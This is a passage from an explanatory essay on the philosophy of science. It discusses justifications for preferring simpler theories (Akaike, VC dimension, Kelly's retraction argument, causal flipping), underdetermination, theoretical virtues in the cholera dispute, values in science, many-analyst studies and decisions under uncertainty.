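where L is the probability of the data according to the family's best-fitting member and k is the number of adjustable parameters. (Akaike multiplied this by −2, so lower numbers are better on his scale.) The best-fitting member fits partly by matching the noise in the sample, which new data won't repeat. Under certain conditions, including a large sample, ln(L) overstates how well that member will fit new data from the same source by about k on average. Akaike subtracts k to correct for this.

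The fair coin has no adjustable parameters and the unknown bias has one. The table compares their scores with the Bayesian verdict. (The first sample is too small for Akaike's approximation to be very accurate.)

| Result | Score of fair coin | Score of unknown bias | Bayesian odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 heads in 10 | −6.9 | −7.7 | 2.3 to 1 for fair |
| 60 heads in 100 | −69.3 | −68.3 | 1.1 to 1 for fair |
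| 600 heads in 1,000 | −693.1 | −674.0 | About 20 million to 1 for bias |

The two methods disagree in the middle row, where Akaike's criterion slightly favours the unknown bias. They are used to answer different questions, but with enough data both stop favouring the simpler hypothesis if it is wrong.

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that Akaike's result explains why simplicity matters. A family of curves with many parameters is more likely to fit noise, so the number of parameters helps scientists estimate how accurately the family will predict. On this reading, scientists who care about prediction and know that their data contain errors have a reason to consider simplicity, even if they don't assume that nature is simple.

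A hypothesis can be good for prediction even if people know it is false. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.51. After ten tosses, the observed share of heads will typically be off by about 0.16, so anyone predicting further tosses will usually do better by assuming a fair coin than by using that share. This is a reason to use the simpler hypothesis but not to believe it.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson add that good predictions about an undisturbed system may be useless for predicting the effects of an intervention. The number of ashtrays in a region may predict its cancer rate accurately, but banning ashtrays might do very little to reduce it. They also point out that Ockham's razor seems just as compelling when the data contain no noise, which Akaike's argument can't explain. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) reports a consensus that Akaike's criterion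 offers limited lessons for science as a whole. The criterion does not help explain, for example, why astronomers should prefer Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's.

Sterkenburg defends a related argument from the mathematics of machine learning. Suppose a program has to learn from labelled pictures which ones show a sea bass. It chooses from a class of possible rules, and the class's *capacity* (or VC dimension) is the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way. Straight lines drawn on a sheet of paper, for instance, can separate some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four. If the capacity is d and the program learns from m pictures, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on new pictures differs from its error rate on the old ones by at most a constant times

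√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m).

For large d, a class with a hundred times the capacity needs about a hundred times as many pictures for the same guarantee. So a researcher who wants the sample to be a reliable guide to new cases has to give up some fit in exchange for simplicity. One way is to start with a series of classes and choose the rule with the lowest total when its error rate on the sample is added to a penalty for the capacity of its class.

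This argument doesn't assume that the best rule is simple, and unlike Akaike's, it gives a guarantee for samples of a given size. But the guarantee covers only new cases from the same source, so the ashtray example is a problem for this argument too. The argument also doesn't imply that any rule in the class is good, although if all of them were bad, a high error rate in the sample would probably show it.

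### Fewer changes of mind

In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, Kelly (2007) defends the preference for simple theories as a way to find the truth rather than to make predictions. He argues that people who prefer simple theories take a more direct route to the truth, even if the truth is complicated.

Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, explains the idea with Goodman's emeralds. Suppose either all emeralds are green, or those that people first examine after some unknown date are blue. Somebody who believes "all green" until a blue emerald turns up will change her mind at most once. Somebody who believes the change will come in 2050 may change his mind twice, first when green emeralds keep turning up after 2050 and again if blue ones appear later. He might be lucky and never change it. Kelly claims only that the first person does better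 in the worst case.

The same reasoning applies to curves. A very flat parabola can look straight for a long time. Suppose a researcher uses a method that is sure to reach the truth eventually. If she announces a parabola before she has detected any bend, and the data stay straight, she will have to switch to a line at some point. The bend may then appear, and she will have to return to the parabola. If she had kept to the line until the bend appeared, she would have changed her mind once instead of twice.

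Kelly and Mayo-Wilson state the general result as a theorem. They compare methods that eventually reach the truth and never choose a theory that the data have refuted. Under certain conditions on the question, the methods that keep the worst-case number of retractions as low as possible are exactly those that follow two rules:

- Choose a theory only if it is the single simplest one compatible with the data, and otherwise suspend judgement.
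- Keep the theory for as long as it remains the simplest.

Choosing theories partly at random does not improve on this. A theory's complexity is roughly the number of times the data could force a researcher to change her theory before she reaches it. The worst case is assessed separately for each level of complexity, because if curves of any degree are possible, there is no overall limit to how often she may have to change her mind. The online notebook *Occam's Razor* calls some of this work's definitions "less-than-compelling" but treats the problem as solvable.

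### Causal conclusions that reverse

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, applied this defence to causal inference. There, they proved, even the best methods may have to reverse their conclusions again and again. Their *causal flipping theorem* makes these assumptions:

- Researchers only observe, and larger samples contain more independent cases from the same system.
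- The causal Markov condition and faithfulness hold, and there are no loops or hidden common causes.
- The system could be any linear one with Gaussian noise, or any one whose variables have finitely many values.
- The method is *consistent*, which means that its probability of giving the right answer approaches 1 as the sample grows, whatever the true graph is.
- There are k measured variables that seem to have no connection with any others.

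Suppose the data now suggest that X causes Y. The theorem implies that there is a possible true system, arbitrarily close to the one the data suggest, in which the method will reverse the arrow between X and Y k times as the sample grows. At each stage, the probability that the method gives the next answer in the sequence can be arbitrarily close to 1. This holds however strong the link between X and Y is.

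An invented example shows how weak effects can reverse a conclusion about a strong one. Let B be bullying, A aggression, G gaming and I the speed of a family's internet connection, each measured so that its standard deviation is 1. The truth is that aggression leads to gaming:

A = 0.5B + noise

G = 0.67A − 0.32B + 0.005I + noise.

Bullying increases gaming through aggression by 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.335, but it also reduces gaming directly by 0.32. The net correlation is only 0.015, although gaming and aggression have a correlation of about 0.5. A researcher who draws larger and larger samples will typically reach these conclusions:

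| Number of children | What she finds | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Bullying and gaming each correlate with aggression but apparently not with each other | Gaming causes aggression |
| 50,000 | Bullying and gaming do correlate slightly | The direction is unknown |
| Several million | Internet speed correlates slightly with gaming but not with aggression | Aggression causes gaming |

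In the first row, aggression looks like a collider, a common effect of two independent causes. In the second, each pair of the three variables is linked, so any causal order would fit. In the third, gaming can't be a cause of aggression, because if it were, faster internet would go with more aggression as well as more gaming. In a similar system, further weak links and a fifth variable would later reverse the arrow again.

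A cleverer method can't avoid the problem. Suppose a consistent method has a 99% chance of answering G → A from a sample of 1,000 when that answer is true. Some systems with the opposite arrow produce samples of 1,000 with almost the same probabilities, so the method will probably answer G → A for them too. Since it is consistent, it will reverse this answer once the sample is large enough. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's proof repeats this step, using one of the unconnected variables for each reversal.

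In a large randomised trial, an effect that researchers don't detect is probably too small to matter much. The flipping theorem is more worrying because the undetected effects may be tiny while the disputed effect is large.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also produced such reversals in simulations. They fixed a true linear system in which X causes Y, drew 100 samples of each size, and ran four standard search programs (PC, CPC, FCI and GES). As the samples grew, PC, CPC and FCI tended to give the right direction, then the wrong one, then the right one again. GES stopped giving the right direction but was slower to switch to the wrong one. It switched readily in a slightly different system, where the effect of X on Y had a strength of 0.5 and two of the other links had strengths of about 0.025 and 0.005.

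PC and FCI changed their answers more often than necessary. At about 10,000 cases, their chance of giving the true direction rose and then fell. In about a third of its runs, PC failed to detect a dependence and inferred a collider that the data did not support. CPC checks for such mistakes, so it withheld a direction. The direction inferred by mistake happened to be right, but Kelly and Mayo-Wilson count it against PC and FCI because the opposite arrow fitted the data and was equally simple. Their judgment makes sense for a researcher who wants a good general method, since the same mistake could just as easily produce a wrong answer.

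### What non-Gaussian noise changes

The theorem depends on allowing Gaussian noise or variables with finitely many values. If effects are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, observations can identify the direction of an arrow even when the variables' independences can't. But this does not by itself show how a method will behave with a finite sample. Genin, in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models*, describes what is possible, assuming linear effects and no loops:

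| | No hidden common causes | Hidden common causes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness holds | A method can keep the chance of a wrong direction low for every sample size | A method can reach the right direction eventually but may reverse its answer on the way |
| Faithfulness may fail | Same as above | The data may not determine the direction |

The results in the first column come from earlier work by Genin and Mayo-Wilson. A method can avoid reversals there by suspending judgement until the data clearly favour one direction, but nobody can say in advance how large a sample this will take. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson had already noted this drawback in methods that give no direction until they find clear signs of non-Gaussian noise.

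The reversals return when variables can share hidden causes. Genin proved that systems in which Y causes X and the two share hidden causes can approximate a system in which X causes Y as closely as one likes. Stronger assumptions about the noise may solve this, but researchers would have to defend them.

### Whether fewer changes of mind justify belief

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson argue that if reversals are unavoidable, the best methods are those that reverse no more often than they must, and that these are the methods that prefer simple graphs. They do not conclude that researchers should give up on learning causes from observations.

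Fitzpatrick objects that Kelly's argument gives no reason to trust a theory's next prediction. Pilots rely on standard aerodynamics, but rival theories fit every flight so far and imply that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. If the standard theory is favoured because it is simpler, a defence of simplicity should explain why people can fly tomorrow with confidence. Kelly's argument implies only that believing the standard theory now is part of the most direct route to the truth, however long that route is.

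Kelly could reply that it is unreasonable to demand more, because nobody has solved the problem of induction. Fitzpatrick accepts that nobody has solved it but thinks a defence of scientific method must still support some confidence in predictions, and he is right that Kelly's argument does not. The argument is a good reason to adopt a method for long-term research, but a parent deciding today whether to take away a console needs to know how probable it is that gaming causes aggression.

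### How causal search builds in simplicity

Causal search needs some preference for simplicity. A graph in which every variable is linked to every other implies no independences, so the Markov condition allows it whatever the data are. *Causal Razors* (Lam, 2023) compares more than a dozen assumptions that researchers use to narrow the choice further.

The best-known simplicity assumption about causal graphs is faithfulness, which excludes a graph if the data contain independences that the graph does not imply. This removes graphs with superfluous arrows. Another is frugality, which keeps only the graphs with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition. Frugality is logically weaker than faithfulness. Researchers study weaker assumptions because methods that rely on them may still work in some cases where faithfulness fails.

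Lam illustrates the danger with contraceptive pills, which slightly raise the risk of a stroke but also prevent pregnancy, which raises it too. If the two effects nearly cancel, a modest sample may show no correlation between pills and strokes, and a program that assumes faithfulness will leave out the direct arrow from pills to strokes. Choosing the graph with the fewest arrows does not necessarily prevent this mistake. If the effects cancelled exactly and researchers had measured only pills, pregnancy and strokes, the true graph would have three arrows, but a graph in which pills and strokes both affect pregnancy would fit the same independences with two. Researchers would reject this simpler graph because they know whether the pregnancy or the stroke came first.

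Another way to measure a graph's simplicity is to count its parameters instead of its arrows. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the two counts are equivalent because each arrow adds one parameter, the strength of the effect. With yes-or-no variables, graphs with the same number of arrows can need different numbers of parameters. A variable with four direct causes needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, while four variables with one cause each need only eight between them. Lam shows that of two graphs that both satisfy the Markov condition, the one with fewer arrows may need more parameters. A researcher who tells a program to prefer the simplest graph therefore has to decide which measure to use.

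### Theories with the same predictions

None of the three defences helps to choose between theories that agree on the probability of every possible data set. Bayes' theorem multiplies the probabilities of two such theories by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The fair coin gained on the unknown bias only because the two hypotheses gave six heads different probabilities. By contrast, X → Y and Y → X can give every set of observations the same probability, if the researcher's priors about the strengths of the effects match. The data then can't favour either model, and a preference for fewer arrows doesn't help because both have the same number.

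Akaike's argument doesn't help here even if one of the theories has an extra parameter. Van Fraassen's variants of Newton's theory, for example, add a speed at which the whole universe drifts. Because this speed affects no prediction, adjusting it can't make the theory fit noise better, so there is no overfitting for a penalty to correct. Kelly's argument fails because it compares methods that are sure to reach the truth eventually, and no method is sure to do so when the data never distinguish between the rivals. According to Fitzpatrick, Kelly accepts this and claims only that Ockham's razor leads to a theory with correct predictions.

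Probability theory does favour simplicity in one modest sense, because adding a claim to a statement never makes it more probable. "Newton's laws hold and the universe drifts at 10 kilometres per second" can't be more probable than "Newton's laws hold". But this is a reason to say nothing about the drift, not to believe that there is none, because "Newton's laws hold and the universe is at rest" adds a claim too.

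### Whether simplicity depends on the language

"Simpler" may also lack a definite meaning, because how simple a description is can depend on the terms or variables used. The distance a stone falls from rest is proportional to the square of the time, so a graph of the distance is a curve when plotted against time and a straight line when plotted against time squared. In Goodman's example, someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can describe emeralds that are always green as changing from grue to bleen. Even the number of arrows in a causal graph can depend on whether a researcher records a brother's and a sister's gaming hours, or the sister's hours and the difference between the two.

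Sterkenburg replies by measuring the simplicity of a class of hypotheses by its capacity instead of by the number of parameters or the shapes of curves. Capacity depends on how many ways the class can sort a set of cases, which relabelling the axes does not change. The number of parameters is a poor substitute. The curves y = sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but varying it can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so their capacity is infinite.

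This is a good answer for classes, but it does not determine which hypotheses belong in a class. A class containing only "all emeralds are green" and a class containing only "all emeralds are grue" each have a capacity of zero. Sterkenburg acknowledges that a small class of complicated-looking hypotheses still has a small capacity.

Kelly replies that a theory's complexity depends on the question under investigation, not on the words used. If the possible answers are "always green" and "green until some date and blue afterwards", then "always green" is simplest, because the data could force a researcher to abandon it at any time. Translating everything into "grue" and "bleen" changes neither the possible answers nor the changes of mind they might require. But if somebody asked a different question, whose possible answers were "always grue" and "grue until some date and bleen afterwards",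 then "always grue" would be simplest. Kelly's reply works for people who agree on the question, but it does not show which question to ask.

Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, denies that any universal principle favours simplicity. He thinks a reasonable appeal to simplicity stands in for facts about the subject. The size of Akaike's penalty, for example, follows from assumptions about how the data arise. A physicist who knows that gravity gives a falling stone a constant acceleration has a reason to expect distance to grow with the square of the time, however she draws the graph. Such facts don't change with the language used to describe them, which makes Norton's the best of the three replies.

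Norton's answer also fits the dispute over smoking. The doctors did not need a general rule that fewer causes are better, because they knew how closely a hidden factor would have to be tied to smoking, and nobody had found one that closely tied. But his answer offers little help in choosing between two complete systems of the world that make the same predictions, because there is no observable fact outside them on which to base the choice.

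## What justifies working with one account

When neither the evidence nor other facts about the subject decide between two accounts, people usually go on working with one of them. Whether this is justified depends on what they are doing with it. To *believe* an account is to think it is true or probably true. To *accept* it for use is to rely on it in predictions and decisions. People can accept a theory they know to be false, as engineers do with Newton's mechanics. To *pursue* an account is to spend time and money developing and testing it. Researchers who compared lung cancer in identical and fraternal twins were pursuing Fisher's idea that a genotype causes both smoking and cancer. This didn't require them to believe the idea or doctors to rely on it.

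Believing an account requires evidence that it is true, while accepting it requires evidence that it will work for the purpose at hand. Two causal graphs that fit the same observations are equally useful for forecasting, but not for planning an intervention. Pursuing an improbable account can be reasonable if testing it takes few resources and the discovery would be important.

### Inference to the best explanation

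The usual defence of believing one account is *inference to the best explanation*, which means concluding that a hypothesis is probably true because it explains the facts best. The philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced the name in 1965. This inference can support the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, because Fisher's genotype does not explain the difference in lung cancer between identical twins when only one of them smoked.

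The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished two meanings of "best" in the advice to accept the best explanation. If it means "likeliest", the advice is empty, because it only tells people to believe what is most probable. If it means "loveliest", the advice is to accept the explanation that would provide the most understanding if it were true. That advice has content, but it needs a defence because a lovely explanation can be false, as Darwin's theory of heredity was. Lipton argued that considering how well a hypothesis would explain the facts helps people judge its probability, which they often can't do directly. On this view, explanation helps people estimate the probabilities in Bayes' theorem but isn't a separate source of support. This modest defence does not answer van Fraassen's objection that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot.

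Even with a complete list, scientists need standards for comparing the explanations. In a lecture published in 1977, Thomas Kuhn named five:

- *Accuracy:* the theory's consequences agree with observations.
- *Consistency:* it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
- *Scope:* it explains more than the facts it was designed to explain.
- *Simplicity:* it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unrelated.
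- *Fruitfulness:* it leads to new discoveries.

Kuhn thought that scientists share these standards but can still reasonably disagree, because each standard is vague and they often conflict. In the sixteenth century, Copernicus's astronomy was about as accurate as Ptolemy's. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones by assuming that the Earth rests at the centre of the universe. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus had a simpler explanation of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. An astronomer who accepted all five standards still had to decide how much each one mattered.

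Kuhn thought it useful that scientists disagree about how to weigh the standards. If they all weighed them the same way, they would all abandon the old theory at the same moment, or nobody would work on a new one long enough to show what it could do. This is a good reason for a scientific community to pursue both theories, but not for an individual scientist to believe the one she is working on.

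### Whether cholera came from air or water

Some philosophers hope that theoretical virtues, the features on lists like Kuhn's, can decide between theories that fit the evidence equally well. On this view, if only one of the theories has the virtues, it is more likely to be true. Tulodziecki replies that this situation hardly ever arises in real science, because a theory that explained little and led to no new research would not have become a serious rival. In a real dispute both theories have virtues, often different ones, and nobody has found a principled way to decide how much explanatory power makes up for a lack of scope.

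One of her examples is the mid-nineteenth-century dispute about cholera. Many medical experts believed that rotting matter gave off *miasmas*, harmful vapours that set off a kind of decomposition in the blood. The London doctor John Snow argued from 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the bowels of other patients, mainly in drinking water.

Snow could explain why miners suffered so badly from cholera. There were no obvious sources of miasma in the pits, but the men ate underground with dirty hands. He could also explain why a brewery in the middle of the Soho outbreak of 1854 had hardly any cases, since it had its own well and its workers drank beer. The miasma theory explained why cholera was worse in hot weather and in crowded or marshy places, and why quarantines failed to stop it. It also led William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, to a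 formula predicting how cholera deaths should decline as the ground rises, and the figures matched it closely. Tulodziecki notes that none of Farr's competitors, including Snow, had anything so precise.

The miasma theory was false, and later theories kept nothing like a miasma. Tulodziecki concludes that a theory's virtues are not a sign of its truth, but she doesn't conclude that they are merely convenient. On her *Epistemic Labour View*, a virtue counts in a theory's favour when it helps scientists achieve one of their current aims in acquiring knowledge. She thinks there are many such aims besides truth, including identifying causes and bringing different fields together. The idea that fairies cause the tides has a kind of unifying power, but this power doesn't help anyone predict the tides on a complicated coastline. Farr's formula, by contrast, helped bring mathematics into the study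 of disease. A virtue can help both sides of a dispute achieve such aims, so it can guide research during the dispute without showing who is right.

A causal graph shows why Farr's success did not settle which theory was right. On the miasma theory, low ground has worse air, and the air causes cholera. On Snow's theory, low ground tends to have dirtier water, and the water causes cholera. Both theories predict that deaths should decline with height. To distinguish them, somebody had to compare people who breathed the same air but drank different water.

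Snow found such people in South London, where two companies supplied houses in the same streets. The Lambeth Company took its water from a cleaner stretch of the Thames, upstream, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company took it from a heavily polluted one. In the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, he counted 37 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Lambeth and 315 per 10,000 supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall. Edmund Parkes, a leading critic, still objected that Snow had not dealt with rival explanations, especially Farr's. But during the 1866 epidemic, Farr himself helped collect data that supported Snow. New evidence ended the dispute, as we would expect on Tulodziecki's view.

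Tulodziecki points to many long disputes in which excellent scientists defended theories that turned out to be false, including the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. A single case would prove little, because a defender of the virtues could reply that theories with virtues are only *usually* true. Together, the cases are good evidence that virtues are a poor guide to which of two serious rivals is true. Virtues may still be a good guide to which theories deserve to be taken seriously, and Tulodziecki herself uses them for that purpose.

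### Acceptance without belief

Van Fraassen thinks science can do without belief in what theories say about unobservable things. According to his *constructive empiricism*, set out in 1980, science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they say about observable things and events is true. To accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate and to commit to working with its concepts. Tulodziecki quotes him as saying that virtues provide "reasons for using a theory, or contemplating it", whether or not the theory is true.

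Van Fraassen calls something observable if human beings can perceive it without instruments. The moons of Jupiter count, because an astronaut could go and look at them, but bacteria do not. A constructive empiricist can therefore accept the modern theory of cholera while believing only what it implies about observable things, such as who will fall ill, and she will still boil her water as carefully as someone who believes in the bacteria.

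The main objection is that claims about future observations also go beyond the evidence. An empirically adequate theory is right about every observable event, past or future, including those nobody will ever see. As with Hume's bread, the past success of boiling water also fits the claim that boiling will stop working tomorrow. If the existence of rival theories is a reason not to believe in bacteria, it seems an equally good reason not to believe that boiled water will be safe tomorrow. A person who believed only what somebody had already observed could not make any decisions.

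Van Fraassen answers that taking one risk does not oblige anyone to take a bigger one. Someone who believes in the bacteria could be wrong in one more way than someone who believes only that the theory is empirically adequate, but no observation could expose that extra error without also showing that the theory is not empirically adequate. This answer shows that his position is consistent, but it does not show that believing in bacteria is unreasonable, and he does not claim that it is. Since underdetermination affects both beliefs, his position rests on a preference for caution.

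Constructive empiricism is also less useful for decisions than it appears. A theory could be right about everything that ever happens and still be wrong about what would happen if someone did something that nobody ever does. A town deciding whether to move its waterworks has to compare what would happen if it did with what would happen if it didn't, and it will observe only one of the two. So the town has to believe more than that its theory fits all actual observations.

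### Whether values should fill the gap

If the evidence doesn't settle the choice between theories, scientists have to choose on other grounds, and some philosophers think those grounds are moral and political values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mary Hesse, who wrote in 1980 that it was "only a short step" from Quine's view of evidence to social explanations of the standards scientists use.

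The best-known version of the argument comes from Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). Longino argued that facts support a hypothesis only in the light of background assumptions, and that these assumptions may contain social values that nobody has noticed. One of her examples is the chipped stones that early humans left behind. Some anthropologists saw them as tools men made for hunting, while others saw them as tools women used to gather and prepare plants. The stones fit both interpretations, and which one they seemed to support depended on what the anthropologist already assumed about the roles of men and women in human evolution.

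Longino later argued that lists like Kuhn's are not neutral either. If accepted theories are sexist, a preference for consistency with them will help preserve the sexism. She discussed an alternative list that kept agreement with observation but valued novelty over consistency and a variety of causes over simplicity.

A gap in the evidence does not show that values *should* fill it. Scientists could look for more evidence, rely on standards unrelated to politics, or suspend judgement. Kristen Intemann made this point in 2005, although she was sympathetic to a role for feminist values in science and thought that role needed a different defence. Carrier similarly says in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* that relativism historically grew out of the underdetermination thesis but does not follow from it. This resembles Laudan's complaint that being able to keep a belief is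 different from being rational in keeping it.

Carrier thinks underdetermination is useful for finding out what scientists value. Ancient astronomers knew that the Sun seems to move faster in winter, but they wanted to keep the principle that heavenly bodies move at a constant speed. To do so, they could place the Earth away from the centre of the Sun's circle, or keep it at the centre and add a second, smaller circle. Around 200 BC, Apollonius of Perge proved that the two constructions fit the observations equally well. When scientists prefer one of two such accounts, the observations can't be the reason, so the choice reveals what else they want from a theory. In Carrier's examples, they usually want something like one uniform account instead of two, which is not a political value. His method identifies the values that scientists rely on, but it does not show that those values lead to the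 truth.

The reply succeeds against anyone who infers from the gap alone that political values are a legitimate reason to believe something. It is a much weaker objection to Longino's own recommendation that scientific communities expose their assumptions to criticism from people with different backgrounds. The two groups of anthropologists could each see an assumption that the other had overlooked, which is a good reason to include both in the discussion, whichever is right about the stones.

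### The cost of being wrong

Richard Rudner gave a different argument for values in 1953, and it does not depend on rival theories that fit the evidence equally well. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong the evidence must be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

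The reasoning can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that a drug is safe, and suppose that a regulator has to either approve or reject it. Approving a dangerous drug costs D, and rejecting a safe one costs R. The expected cost of approval is (1 − p) · D and that of rejection is p · R, so approval is better if

p > D / (D + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p only has to exceed 0.5. If approving a dangerous drug is 19 times as bad, p has to exceed 19/20, or 0.95. How bad each mistake is affects how probable safety needs to be before the regulator approves the drug, but not how probable it is that the drug is safe.

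In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that scientists should report probabilities and leave the people who make the decisions to judge how bad each possible error would be. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability also means accepting that the evidence supports that figure.

Heather Douglas made this objection more concrete in 2000 with the example of a study of whether dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists examined slides of rats' livers for tumours, and other pathologists who later examined the same slides reached different counts. Calling a doubtful slide a tumour risks unnecessary regulation, while not calling it one risks leaving people exposed to a poison. Douglas thinks these consequences may properly influence how much evidence a scientist requires, but are never a reason to think a claim is true.

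Jeffrey's division is still a sensible aim. The pathologists could have recorded doubtful slides as doubtful and let others see how much depended on them. But a study may involve hundreds of such judgements, and researchers cannot report them all. How much these judgements matter is partly an empirical question, which researchers have investigated by giving the same data to many people.

### Many analysts, one set of data

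Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers. Two people who did not know the study's purpose rated skin tone from photographs, which were available for about three quarters of the players.

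The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, so the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for players with very light skin. Estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of other variables, such as a player's position or league. The differences in results had no clear connection with the analysts' expertise, their prior expectations, or other analysts' ratings of their methods.

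The estimates varied partly because the question had several meanings. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, point out that some teams apparently measured a simple correlation, while others tried to answer the causal question of racial bias. If defenders get more red cards and dark-skinned players are more often defenders, a team interested in bias should compare players in the same position, while a team interested in the overall difference should compare players across all positions.

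According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025), sociologists who re-examined the project identified four interpretations of the question. They chose one, whether referees are biased, and ran 486 versions of the analysis. Making the question precise made the estimates agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. But the sociologists also warned that a modest unmeasured difference between the players, such as in minutes played, could explain the whole effect, in which case every version of the analysis would be wrong in the same way.

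*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau et al., 2022) reports how 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and 58% were not significant. Breznau and colleagues could not trace about 95% of the variation to any choice they had identified. However, *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) reports that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. Nearly all the teams had found an effect close to zero, and they disagreed mainly about its sign and statistical significance.

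In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), 146 teams estimated the effect of a policy three times, with less freedom each time. At first, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. This range grew to 4.0 points when the organisers prescribed a research design, and fell to 2.4 only when they also gave every team the same cleaned data. Decisions that published papers often mention only briefly, such as which records to leave out, therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of design.

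These projects each used one question, which the organisers might have chosen because it was difficult. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, instead sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each study and gave the original data to at least five analysts. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 new analyses.

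| Result of the new analyses | Share |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original study | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Effect in the opposite direction | 2% |
| Effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% |
| Effect size within 0.20 standard deviations of the original | 57% |

All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half of them agreed for 80. If each analyst had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree on only about 22 claims (0.74⁵ ≈ 22%). The higher rate of full agreement suggests that some claims hold up better under reanalysis than others. All the analysts agreed with nearly half of the conclusions from experiments, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. This makes sense, because researchers who randomise the treatment have fewer decisions to make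 about confounders.

Aczel and colleagues probably underestimated the problem in some ways, because they left out studies whose data they could not obtain or whose results they could not reproduce, and because the analysts had seen the original papers. But some analysts may have wanted to find something new, which could have had the opposite effect. As in the red-card study, analysts with more expertise did not come closer to the original results.

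Other studies suggest that stronger support from earlier research helps analysts agree. In a brain-imaging project, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), at least 80% of the 38 teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about groups of people. They agreed less on hypotheses that earlier research had supported only weakly.

These results support Douglas's claim that analysts use judgement before anyone calculates a probability, but they provide less support for the claim that political values guide that judgement. The red-card analysts' expectations did not explain their results, even on a question about racism, although expectations are not the same as values. Habit may be a better explanation in some cases. In the study of marital status and heart disease, the only two analysts who chose a certain statistical model worked at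 the same institute. Whatever the cause, a margin of error calculated from a single analysis leaves out the differences that another competent analyst would have introduced. A single published estimate from observational data therefore deserves less confidence than its margin of error suggests.

### Acting before the question is settled

People often have to act while the evidence still leaves several accounts open. Suppose that in 1854 a town is considering moving its waterworks upstream. The officials think that Snow's story has a probability of 0.7. The move costs 4 units and gains 10 if the story is true, but nothing if it is false. On average, moving is therefore worth

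0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3.

The officials should move the waterworks, even though there is a 30% chance that Snow is wrong. Moving is worthwhile whenever the chance that he is right is above 40%, so they do not need to agree on the exact figure.

They could also run an experiment first. If it were certain to give the right answer, they would move the waterworks only if Snow's story were true, and would then gain 10 − 4 = 6. Before the experiment, their expected gain is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, which is 1.2 more than if they moved at once. The difference comes from the 30% chance of avoiding a move that would waste 4 (0.3 × 4 = 1.2). The experiment is therefore worth up to 1.2, minus any harm the delay does.

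Real experiments are less reliable. If this one gave the right answer 80% of the time whichever story was true, it would be worth only 0.12. At 75%, it would be worth nothing, because an experiment is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. Even after a result against Snow, the probability of his story would be about 0.44, and the officials should still move the waterworks.

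The same numbers show how pursuit differs from acceptance. If Snow's story had a probability of only 0.1, moving the waterworks would lose 3 units on average, so the officials should not act on it. But a decisive experiment would still be worth up to 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 units, so they would have a reason to test the story even though they did not believe it.

If rival explanations all support the same action, the choice among them can wait. Snow and the miasma theorists could agree that a town should drain its cesspools, because Snow feared sewage seeping into the wells and the miasma theorists feared the smell. But they had reason to disagree about where the sewage should go. In the late 1840s London's sewer authorities, worried about bad air, flushed it into the Thames, from which much of the city drank.
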